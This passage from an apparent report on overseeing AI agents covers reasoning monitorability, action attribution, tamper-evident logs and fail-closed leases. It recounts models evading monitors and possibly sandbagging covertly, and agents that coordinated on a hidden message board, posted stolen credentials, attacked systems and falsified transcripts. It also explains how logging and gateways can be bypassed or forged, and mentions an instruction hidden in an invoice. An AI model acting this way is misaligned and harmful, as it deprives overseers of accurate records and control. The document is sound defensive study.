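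Astra also has more control over its reasoning text than Sol. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In some tests that called for evasion, Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors.

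OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. These are good reasons not to assume that Astra is deceiving its users, but they do not explain the decline in monitorability, which also occurred in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Monitors that read both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage in several tests, but OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

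The causes are uncertain. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in the model's architecture did not make its reasoning easier to control. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. They mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became unreadable. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are safe, but the system card does not give the limit.

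Customers may have even less to read than OpenAI does. In AISI's tests, the user interface did not always return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cybersecurity runs. If this happened to the printing firm, its log could contain every tool call and still have no explanation for most of them. A monitor that depends on the reasoning should treat a missing summary as missing evidence, not as a sign that nothing was wrong.

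Another possible record is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes before producing text. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) derives a safety score for a run from this activity, and OpenAI is investigating similar methods. These methods could detect something that never appears in the model's text. However, a firm that rents a model through an online service normally cannot access the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the provider to run the monitor and report the results.

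## Joining records across agents and organisations

Every entry in the invoice log came from one agent working for one bookkeeper. When several agents work at once, or a job continues at another company, a reader also has to figure out whose action each record describes. Attribution means being able to tell which agent took an action, who it was acting for, and under which instruction.

Suppose the printing firm has two agents running, and both use the same account, `office-agent`. The owner has asked one to send a quotation to a customer, Marlow Books. The bookkeeper has asked the other to check October's wages. The firm's systems record six actions:

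| Line | Time | Account | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:01 | office-agent | Read the price list |
| 2 | 10:02:03 | office-agent | Read the wages file |
| 3 | 10:02:04 | office-agent | Read an email from Marlow Books |
| 4 | 10:02:07 | office-agent | Read the October timesheets |
| 5 | 10:02:10 | office-agent | Save a document called "October summary" |
| 6 | 10:02:12 | office-agent | Email an attachment to Marlow Books |

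Nothing is wrong if the wages agent read the wages file, but if the quotation agent read it, the attachment may contain the staff's pay. The timestamps show the order of the lines but not which agent produced each one. Six lines can be divided between two agents in 2⁶ = 64 ways, or 62 if each agent did at least one thing, and more precise clocks would not rule out any of these. Assigning each line to the agent whose instructions it fits seems natural, but it assumes that each agent kept to its task, which is the point in doubt.

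### How a trace identifier travels

The usual remedy is to send an identifier along with the work. Under W3C Trace Context, a web standard for doing this, the process goes as follows:

1. The harness creates a trace identifier for the whole job and a span identifier for its own piece of work.
2. When it calls another program, it puts both identifiers in a header, a labelled line that accompanies the request.
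3. The program it called opens its own span under the same trace identifier and records the caller's span as the parent.
4. If that program calls a third, it passes on the trace identifier with its own span identifier.
5. The log store gathers all the spans with that trace identifier and uses the parent links to arrange them in a tree.

Every program on the route has to pass the identifier on. If one doesn't, later work usually continues normally, but its records are no longer connected to the earlier ones.

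| Where the identifier gets lost | What happens | What the log then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | The harness starts a second agent and passes it only the task | Two unrelated jobs |
| Queue | The sender does not copy the identifier into the queued message | A job with no visible origin, perhaps hours later |
| Retry | The harness repeats a failed task under a new trace identifier | One failed job and one successful job |
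| Agent-to-agent protocol | The agents exchange tasks and results but no trace identifier | A separate log for each agent |
| Outside service | The other company ignores the identifier or keeps its records private | An outgoing call and a reply, with nothing between them |

Even observability software can lack traces that follow a request across agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which an orchestrator passes engineers' requests to specialised agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025. Each agent writes its own log, and the system does not yet pass trace identifiers over A2A, so anyone following a request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. In the paper's main example, a question about costs involves all six agents. The paper lists only five as instrumented,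 leaving out the one that generates data schemas, so the joined logs would still lack that agent's activity.

### Who authorised an action, and what caused it

Even a perfect trace of which call led to which may not show for whom the agent was acting. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) treats the chain of calls and the delegation of authority as separate structures. Mishra and Sharad, who work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can produce many unconnected traces, for instance when an agent searches several tools in parallel, and a single trace can contain several delegations if an agent hands part of a job to another under narrower authority.

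A system is called delegation-observable if, for every delegation, someone can reconstruct from telemetry all the events under it, including those under any further delegations it led to. The reconstruction must not rely on guessing that events are related because they happened close together in time, and it must still work when jobs overlap, agents retry, or several agents cooperate.

Ordinary logs and traces cannot guarantee that events can be matched to the right delegation. Suppose a log records the times, accounts and causal links of two or more events, but none of these fields identifies a delegation. The log would be the same however the events were divided between two delegations, so nobody can work out the right division from it.

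The paper's six-event illustration of this result contains a mistake. It compares dividing the events by trace with dividing them by tool, but the three events in the first trace are also the only three that use Drive, so the two divisions are identical. In a later example that does work, an agent makes five calls, some to a document store and the rest to Slack, each in its own trace. The calls look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by tool, and five when grouped by trace.

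The mistake does not affect the proof, but the proof shows only that ambiguity is possible. If the printing firm ran one job at a time, the bookkeeper could sort its log by time.

### A gateway that records the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway for tool calls that does four things:

1. It issues an identifier for each delegation and ties it to the authenticated person or service that granted it.
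2. It attaches that identifier to every tool call under the delegation. If a sub-agent receives a delegation of its own, the record names the parent.
3. It translates each tool's operations into common verbs such as read, write, share and invoke.
4. If a call arrives without a delegation, it marks the call as unbound, so that a reader can tell an action without a known delegation from a missing record.

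A plain session number would not be enough, because retries and sub-agents can create several sessions under one delegation, and the numbers do not show which session led to which.

With this gateway, line 2 of the printing firm's log would include the identifier of either the owner's job or the bookkeeper's, even if one agent were doing both. Because the gateway does not record contents, the log could show that the quotation job had read the wages file and then sent an email outside the firm, but not whether the attachment contained anyone's pay.

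The records can also be checked for actions outside a job's original scope. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales, and the agent then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a broad Slack channel. Software could flag the first use of a new kind of resource when nobody has approved wider authority. The paper does not measure how often such a flag would be right.

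Its main experiment simulates 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 3,000 runs of each of three kinds of work. Between 60% and 80% of events have trace identifiers. Mishra and Sharad then try to reconstruct each delegation without using the gateway's identifiers. The table gives medians:

| Simulated work | Unconnected pieces per delegation | Events found from traces alone | Events found with a time window | Groupings consistent with the log, using a time window |
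|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads across several tools | 35 | 6% | 100% | 169 |
| Agents that start other agents | 1 | 100% | 100% | 10,856 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 55 | 4% | 100% | 130 |

These figures follow the paper's results table. Its text attributes the 10,856 groupings to traces alone, and the two cannot both be right.

The 100% scores for time windows overstate how well the method works, because they measure how many of a delegation's events it finds but not how many events from other delegations it wrongly includes. A method that put every event into one group would also score 100%. Even on this measure, one delegation in twenty lost at least 21% of its events in the parallel work and 32% in the repeated attempts.

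The gateway method finds every event and produces one grouping, but only for calls that pass through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad state that this guarantee follows from the design, so it is not an experimental finding. Their simulation sent 80% of tool calls through the gateway, so the guarantee did not cover about a fifth of them.

The overhead was low in a smaller test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, which would add about 1.2 megabytes to a run of 5,000 steps. The gateway delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Answering a question took one to three joins and other operations on the logs, down from 6 to 14. The authors expect higher overheads in production, but even overheads several times larger would be a weak reason to do without attribution.

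### What the gateway cannot see

Like any gateway, this one does not record calls that bypass it, so none of the background script's 500 direct uploads would carry a delegation. Mishra and Sharad argue that a firm can detect such evasion by comparing its list of tools with the tools that produced records. That comparison would reveal a tool with no records at all, but it would miss an agent that sent 99 emails through the gateway and one around it.

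Someone with legitimate access can also split a suspicious job into harmless-looking parts. In the paper's example, ten delegations each read one sensitive document and an eleventh shares the results. Searching delegations by who granted them still finds all eleven.

Tracing the source of an instruction is harder. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to email the wages file, and the agent obeys. The gateway correctly attributes the email to the bookkeeper's delegation, because the agent used her authority. Someone who read only that record might blame her for an instruction she never gave. To find where the instruction came from, an investigator needs the text the model received, which the gateway does not keep.

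The gateway also does not change the records of the services behind it. If it logs in to the order database as `office-agent` for every job, the database's history still shows one account. The gateway does not help an accountant who has only that history, unless it also passes the delegation identifier to the database and the database stores it.

### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI's research environment had the same problem as the printing firm, on a much larger scale. Its agents installed software from a shared package server. By design, many research workloads logged in to that server with the same credential, so its account field could not distinguish them. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution of models' network actions among the risks that the environment's controls were supposed to address.

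The agents needed only this credential to build their first message board, so the account name did not distinguish posting a note from any other use of the server. To find out which agent had written a note, an investigator had to look beyond the account name, for example by comparing the server's records with the transcripts of individual runs.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. Removing it improves attribution only if each workload gets its own credential. According to the company's timeline, agents obtained anonymous access tokens from the rebuilt server on 9 July, and a request made with such a token does not identify even the group of workloads it came from. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

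Stolen credentials caused a different attribution error. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. When an agent used one of these credentials, attributing the action by account would have identified a specific user who had nothing to do with it.

The board also made it harder to trace an action to its cause. On 11 July, one run obtained a credential for Hugging Face's production systems, agents shared it on the board, and a separate run later used it. Even if OpenAI had recorded every delegation perfectly, those records would have linked the final action only to the last run. Only the credential connected the two runs, because it appeared in the records of both.

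SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends limiting permissions, using short-lived credentials and monitoring machine accounts. For attribution, the most useful short-lived credentials would be unique to each run and expire when it ends. An agent could still give its credential away, as agents did in July, so the server should also check that each request comes from the machine it issued the credential to.

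### How two companies recognised one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who had run the agents or which model they used. It had a log of the attackers' actions but had not traced them to OpenAI.

OpenAI approached the same events from the other end. While investigating the alert of 19 July, its security team found that agents had used a customer's account at an outside storage service as a staging area. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved from that account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Three pieces of evidence then connected the investigations:

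- Hugging Face had already rotated two of the credentials, meaning that it had replaced them and made the old ones useless.
- The hostname of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account appeared there too.

In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI discovered its role in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

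The rotated credentials were not conclusive, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution and might have rotated a credential that no attacker had used. OpenAI's report says only that the credentials made a common incident possible. The hostname was much stronger evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and the storage account made coincidence even less plausible. Nobody had created these details to join records, but they linked the two companies' records because both companies had kept them and someone compared them.

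Neither company says when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face already had it when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July, and had mentioned it then, OpenAI could have recognised its own server two days before the alert, and before the agents attacked its internal systems on 19 July.

### How much organisations should share

The match needed only a few credentials, a hostname and an account name, so neither company had to hand over its full logs. Companies could routinely share identifiers like these with much less risk than sharing complete transcripts, which may contain customers' messages, working credentials and details of how a company builds its agents.

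Even identifiers can reveal private information. If the printing firm sent the same delegation identifier to its bank and its supplier, those two companies could combine their records of what the bookkeeper's agent did. The firm could instead give each company a different random identifier and keep the list that connects them. The bank and the supplier could then join their records only with the firm's help, which protects privacy but slows an investigation if the firm is uncooperative or no longer exists.

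Credentials are easier to compare safely than hostnames or account names. They are usually long and random, so two companies can exchange hashes of stolen credentials and look for matches without revealing the credentials. Hostnames and account names are easier to guess, so hashing hides them poorly. They can also mislead, because an attacker may have passed through an innocent company's server. Publishing its name could damage that company or warn the attacker, so a private inquiry should come first.

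OpenAI's report calls the storage company "Organization 1" and does not name the account the agents used. This protects the company and its customer, but it also prevents other firms from searching their own logs for the account. OpenAI could give the account name privately to firms that have reason to look for it.

Security is a good reason to be cautious about sharing complete logs. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model on its own machines, which also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, inside the company. If it had sent the same records to several partners, someone could have stolen them from any of those partners as well.

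Investigators can use identifiers to match records of the same event, but not to explain why the agents acted as they did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved. It also wants them to search training data for similar behaviour. A company could reasonably refuse to publish most of this and still let investigators examine it.

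OpenAI tried a limited form of such access after the intrusion. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers learn more from that statement than from an unexplained redaction, and OpenAI did not have to publish the raw logs. The arrangement still depended on OpenAI's consent, and the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the first message board posts in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A standing agreement made before an incident could let investigators set the dates.

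## Whether the record can be trusted

An investigator with full access to a company's transcripts still needs to know whether they are accurate. The entry for step 8 of the invoice run states that the agent changed order 78 to £4,860. A reader can rely on that entry, and on the log around it, only if the log has four properties:

- Authenticity: the harness wrote the entry, and nobody else with access to the file added it.
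- Integrity: nobody has changed the entry since.
- Completeness: no entry is missing, such as an earlier edit to the same order.
- Truth: the order really had changed to £4,860 when the harness wrote the entry.

Cryptography can show that log entries are authentic and unaltered, and it can reveal some missing entries, but no log format can guarantee that the entries are true. If a bug makes the order database reply "Saved" without saving anything, the harness will write an authentic, unaltered entry recording a save that never happened.

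### A hash chain with five entries

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy version turns each entry into a number by adding its step number to any sum of money in it, in pounds. It then multiplies the previous hash by 13, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is zero.

| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Hash |
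|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 6: order 78 is £4,680 | 4,686 | 13 × 0 + 4,686 = 4,686 | 686 |
| 2 | Step 7: no messages found | 7 | 13 × 686 + 7 = 8,925 | 925 |
| 3 | Step 8: order 78 changed to £4,860 | 4,868 | 13 × 925 + 4,868 = 16,893 | 893 |
| 4 | Step 9: £4,860 paid | 4,869 | 13 × 893 + 4,869 = 16,478 | 478 |
| 5 | Step 10: summary written | 10 | 13 × 478 + 10 = 6,224 | 224 |

Suppose somebody later wants to hide what happened to order 78.

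- If they alter entry 3 to read £4,680, its hash works out at 713, but the log has 893. If they also replace 893 with 713, entry 4 works out at 138 instead of 478.
- If they delete entry 3, entry 4 follows entry 2 and works out at 894 instead of 478.
- If they cut off entries 4 and 5, the other three still check out, and the log looks like that of a run that stopped before the payment. The bookkeeper can detect this only if someone elsewhere holds the latest hash, 224.
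- If they alter entry 3 and recalculate every later hash, the chain is consistent again and ends in 804. Here too, only an outside copy of 224 gives them away.

If the harness never records the order change, checking the chain won't reveal the omission. The harness numbers the payment as step 8 and the summary as step 9, so the numbers have no gap. Every hash is correct, and the chain ends in 618, which would match an outside copy of the latest hash.

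The toy formula is easy to cheat because adding £1,000 to an entry leaves its hash unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, applies SHA-256 to the previous hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents. Its checking tool recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

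### Keys and signatures

A keyed hash stops an intruder who lacks the key from recalculating the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including edits, deletions from the middle and swapped entries. The chain detected all 500 attempts. None of the attempts cut off the end of the log, which a keyed chain cannot detect without outside help.

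The harness needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over its machine may find the key there. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect the entries already written that takes little computation. The machine uses a fresh key for each entry, derives the next key from it with a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but cannot recover the earlier keys, so any change to the first 500 entries is detectable. The intruder can still forge everything from entry 501 onwards. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes Kelsey's caveat that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

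*NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to time-stamp documents. It credits Crosby and Wallach with a more efficient tamper-evident log, which arranges the hashes in a tree. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries then takes about 20 hashes, without recomputing the whole chain.

Digital signatures are more useful than keyed hashes when outsiders need to check a log, because anyone who has the key to check a keyed hash can also use it to forge one. The harness signs with a private key, and others check the signature with a public key that cannot produce signatures. The printing firm could therefore let its accountant check the log without giving her the key needed to forge entries. But a signature identifies only the key that made it, so if the firm's two agents both sign as `office-agent`, their signatures do not show which of them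 sent the email to Marlow Books.

### Storage that the agent cannot rewrite

A hash chain can reveal that an entry was deleted but cannot restore it, so the log also needs protection from the agent. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness keep its log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. An agent can change files and its own long-term memory, and rolling back a run removes part of the session's history.

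The firm can give the harness a credential that can only add log entries, and require a different credential to delete them. The owner should keep the deletion credential off the machines the agents use, because agents may find stored credentials, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. Some storage services can also lock a file so that nobody can delete it for a fixed period.

Even with append-only storage, a faulty or compromised harness can write false entries. An agent can also trigger so many accurate entries that the important ones are hard to find. Shah and Kathrotia list this flooding and actions that bypass logging as problems their design does not solve. The design also assumes that the operator, the company running the system, does not rewrite the stored entries.

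That assumption fails when the operator has an interest in the outcome. If the printing firm and Brandt Inks dispute the £180, the firm controls the log that might settle it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the log.

Keeping copies of the latest hash outside the firm reduces this need for trust. Every hour, the firm could email its accountant the latest hash and the number of entries in the log. A year of hourly SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, would take up less than 300 kilobytes, and the accountant would not see the log's contents. Entries written since the last email remain unprotected, and at ten steps a minute there could be 600 of them. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because a crash can also remove the end of the log.

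Privacy rules can require a firm to delete old data, which would normally break the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes cover short fingerprints of the contents, so the software can erase the contents after the retention period, leave the entries in place, and still verify the chain.

### Entries that are false from the start

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant. In 14 runs they made aider omit the model's reply from the log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

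Logs can mislead without any such interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three, the harness rejects the whole reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with unmodified SWE-agent, 19 logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Because these calls never ran, the logs missed no effects on the world, but a reader could not tell what the model had tried to do. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

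Careful reading often fails to show whether a log has been altered, so it is a poor substitute for a better record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked three AI models to identify the altered logs. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. By majority vote of three, human readers flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

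Agents can also cause false entries. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined after the Hugging Face intrusion, and could not rule out larger falsifications they had missed. OpenAI, by contrast, says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

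These accounts are hard to reconcile, because the transcripts containing falsified passages came from OpenAI. Its monitors may read a different copy, or OpenAI may mean that no agent changed an entry after the harness had written it. In the second case, the transcripts could be unaltered and still contain false results. OpenAI could clear this up by explaining where its monitors' copy comes from and whether it contains the same passages. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address its claim.

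They also found that the agents showed no apparent tendency to manipulate their chain of thought, even while falsifying other parts of the transcript, so a monitor that read the reasoning might have noticed the falsification attempts. It would be unwise to count on this with a model that can control its reasoning text as well as GPT-6 Astra can.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments sent to people outside a firm. The log passes verification, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the explanation open until another record shows who sent the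 fourth email.

Zhao also proves that stronger cryptography cannot solve this problem. If an agent sends three approved emails in a month, its log is identical, down to the last signature and hash, to the log it would have if it had also sent a fourth email without approval and the log had omitted it. Nobody who reads only that log can tell whether every email was approved. To support that claim, an auditor needs evidence that would reveal an unapproved email, such as the records of a gateway that every email must pass through.

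A single email from the agent is enough to disprove the claim if a complete, independent record of approvals contains no approval for it. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that grants permissions had no record of one. The chat entry might be genuine, but it shows only that the window registered a click under the user's account. The email broke the firm's policy, which required permission from the server.

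Dai and colleagues built a second, independent log and measured how well it worked. Software outside the harness recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this log, and in the main test it could reach the model only through the logging software. They compared the second log with the harness's own. Anything found only in the second log had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything found only in the harness's log had been invented or altered.

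The comparison exposed all 28 of the false aider logs. In a later test on 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. An AI model that knew the rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check, but after a one-line repair the check caught all 50 fabrications in the second round. The researchers also made a harness report failed software tests as passed, to both the model and the log. The recorded messages contained the same false result, but the second log also held the test program's own exit code, which revealed the failure in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

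This is good evidence that an independent record works, although the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and the method assumes that whoever runs the second log is honest. The researchers could partly check that assumption in the later test, because the model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched exactly. Such records seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues found none in an audit of 16 agent frameworks, done mainly by a language model, that outsiders could check without trusting the framework itself.

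The printing firm already has two independent records, its bank statements and the order database's history, and it could add a network log. Each covers only the actions that leave a trace in that system.

### Audita: signed messages between agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply these methods to groups of software agents and robots. When such a group causes an accident, the companies involved may blame one another and dispute the logs. In ordinary telemetry, a span shows which call led to another, but usually nothing proves who wrote it. Audita adds several kinds of evidence:

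1. The agent that sends a message signs it, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends.
2. A recorder stores the message with a receipt for its delivery.
3. At fixed intervals, the recorder combines the hashes of all new messages into one hash, links it to the previous one, and publishes it to every company involved.

If a message or receipt refers to something that is no longer in the record, the audit marks it as missing and names its author. An agent can still leave a gap by acting on a message without listing it, because the agents write the lists themselves.

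Audita then gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. For example, if either of two commands would have caused the accident on its own, the sender of each gets ½. Du and Chen measured error as the total difference between Audita's figures and the correct ones.

Du and Chen first added forged messages to Audita's record and to a copy without signatures or seals. The error was zero with Audita and reached 0.365 with the unsigned copy, where the forgeries incriminated an innocent agent in all 450 trials. They treat the guarantee behind this result as a check of the mechanism, because the audit discards messages with invalid signatures before it assigns responsibility.

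The deletion tests are more informative. In 450 trials, Audita flagged every deletion and identified the missing message's author. It also replaced its single estimate of responsibility with a range that always included the correct value. An investigator would learn that evidence was missing and how much it might matter, which an ordinary trace rarely shows.

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. A firm that rents its model through an online service usually cannot rerun the system exactly and would have to rely on statistical evidence. OpenAI's agents would have violated the second assumption in July, when they coordinated through an improvised message board. Du and Chen tested such a violation by moving 31% of the coordination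 outside the recorded channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility on its scale, but it did not assign too much to anyone in 1,200 trials. These results come from simulations, and Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots or in a working business.

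## What limits an agent while no one can see it

Even a log that nobody can forge is useless to an overseer while a broken connection keeps it on the agent's machine. An agent that keeps working after it loses its monitor is fail-open, and one that stops is fail-closed. OpenTelemetry's default settings make an agent fail-open, because a full queue discards records and the harness keeps running. A firm that has never considered the matter is therefore probably running fail-open agents.

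Stopping seems the obvious rule for an agent that can move money. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Someone would have intervened if they had seen the agent do harm.
2. Stopping the agent is safer than letting it continue.
3. Software can tell a lost link from a quiet one.
4. The stop takes effect outside the agent, on everything the agent has set in motion.

### When stopping helps, and when it does damage

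Suppose the printing firm's bookkeeper reads the agent's log at nine each morning. The link to the log store fails at noon and recovers at 12:20, and the records stay on disk in the meantime. The next morning she reads the same log she would have read without the outage, so halting the agent would have lost 20 minutes of work and prevented nothing. Even live monitoring doesn't guarantee intervention. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to its source and let the run continue.

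The rule for pausing after an alarm, *p* × *H* > *C*, needs another factor when there is no monitor to raise the alarm. Halting the agent for an hour is then worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the agent starts something harmful in that hour, *q* is the chance that monitoring would have led someone to prevent the harm, and *H* and *C* are still the harm and the cost of stopping. If *p* is one in 2,000, *H* is £50,000 and the missing monitor would have prevented half of such harms, halting is worthwhile if it costs less than £12.50 an hour. If the same fault has also cut off the agent's tools and made harm five times as likely, that limit rises to £62.50. For harm that can't be undone by the next morning, *q* is zero for the bookkeeper's checks, so losing them is no reason to halt the agent.

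The claim that stopping is safer is hardest to defend when a database migration is half finished. Suppose the agent is moving 40,000 orders from an old table to a new one in batches of 1,000, and has locked the old table so that nobody can change an order during the move. The monitor fails after batch 23. If the harness freezes the agent there, 17,000 orders are missing from the new table and staff can't edit them in the old one. At ten seconds a batch, the agent could have finished in under three minutes, but freezing it leaves the firm without a working order system until the monitor recovers.

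The firm can avoid most of this by planning for interruption. If each batch either completes or leaves no changes, and staff keep using the old table until all 40,000 orders have moved, the agent can stop between any two batches without harm. Some migrations can't work this way and need an exception, which should cover a fixed script with a time limit and leave the model no further choices. Otherwise an agent could carry on indefinitely because it always had something half done.

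No timeout can fully distinguish a lost link from a quiet one, because a heartbeat that is 30 seconds late looks the same at that moment as one that will never come. A shorter timeout causes more needless pauses but leaves less time for unseen actions, so the firm has to choose which mistake it prefers.

The last premise fails most often in practice. After an agent stops, its background script can keep uploading invoices, and a payment it requested can still be waiting in the bank's queue. In July, OpenAI's agents posted stolen credentials where other agents could pick them up, and ending the run that posted a credential would have left it usable. Ending the model's loop prevents none of this, so the firm also has to block actions where they take effect, at the bank, the database or the gateway for tool calls.

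### Permission that runs out

Leases deal with the uncertainty about lost links by ending the agent's permission when communication stops. Gray and Cheriton introduced them in *Leases* (1989) for computers that share files. As emptysqua.re's *Leases* describes it, the setting was a network of diskless workstations that read and wrote files on one shared server. Each workstation kept copies of files it had read, and a copy could go out of date if another workstation changed the original.

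A lease lets a workstation rely on its copy of a file for a fixed term. If another workstation tries to change the file during that term, the server first requests permission from the leaseholder. If the leaseholder has crashed or the network has failed, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change, without having to determine which of the two happened.

Gray and Cheriton's central claim is that, with leases, failures affect performance but not correctness, and that short leases keep the effect small. A crash may make someone wait, but it doesn't leave anyone relying on an outdated file. In notes also titled *Leases*, one reader of the paper gives ten seconds as an efficient term and warns that the method relies on closely synchronised clocks.

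For an agent, the lease would be permission to act, and the condition for renewing it would be proof that recent records are safe:

1. The gateway numbers each tool call it lets through and sends a record of it to the log store.
2. The store writes the records to disk and confirms the last number up to which it has all of them.
3. If that number is recent enough, a lease service renews the agent's permission for two minutes.
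4. If no renewal arrives, the gateway refuses further calls when the two minutes are up.

The confirmation has to come from the store itself, because a collector that has accepted a record may still lose it.

An agent that takes *r* actions an hour can take about *r* × *L* unseen actions during a lease of *L* hours. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion took about 320 recorded actions an hour on their busiest day. At that rate, a two-minute lease allows 320 × 2/60, or about 11, unseen actions. The printing firm's faster agent could take 20. A five-second delay in sending records adds less than half an action at the Hugging Face rate.

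This bound assumes a steady rate, but an agent might take a hundred actions in a two-minute burst. A lease that expires after two minutes or 11 calls, whichever comes first, caps a burst at 11 calls. It doesn't limit what each call does, so a single call that starts the background script could still lead to 500 uploads.

Two minutes is also too long for the invoice run, which took 59 seconds. With a ten-second lease, renewed at 09:14:30 just before the link failed, the agent could still have altered order 78 at 09:14:31, but its permission would have expired at 09:14:40, 12 seconds before the payment to Brandt Inks.

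Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers only non-Byzantine failures, in which a machine crashes or stops sending messages but does not send false ones. An agent that had taken over its own harness could forge a lease renewal. The gateway should therefore check the lease's expiry against its own clock, and the key that signs renewals should be on a machine the agent cannot reach.

A lease can also be renewed after the monitor that reads the records has crashed, because renewal shows only that the store has them. A stricter lease would require the monitor to confirm the last record it processed.

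When a lease expires, the gateway should refuse tool calls and the harness should stop calling the model. Otherwise the model keeps running with tools that no longer work, and OpenAI found its models especially likely to probe their environment under those conditions during training.

### The price of failing closed

A fail-closed agent halts whenever its monitoring link is down. If the link works 99.9% of the time, the agent is halted for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 99%, it is halted for more than seven hours.

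The length of each outage matters as well as the total downtime. If the harness renews a two-minute lease every 30 seconds, the agent always has at least 90 seconds left when the link fails. It would keep working through 43 separate one-minute outages, but a single 43-minute outage would halt it for about 41 minutes. A longer lease lets the agent work through longer outages, which also allows it to take more actions unseen.

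Losing 43 minutes a month is a minor problem for one agent at a printing firm. A company with 200 agents on the same link would lose about 144 hours of their work, and all the agents would stop at the same time. If a person has to restart each agent, an outage at 3 am may halt work for the rest of the night. With a fail-closed design, anyone who can cut the link can also halt every agent at once, which gives an attacker a new way to disrupt the company. These drawbacks are reasons to fail closed selectively and to give the agent other limits that hold during an outage.

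### Limits that work without a connection

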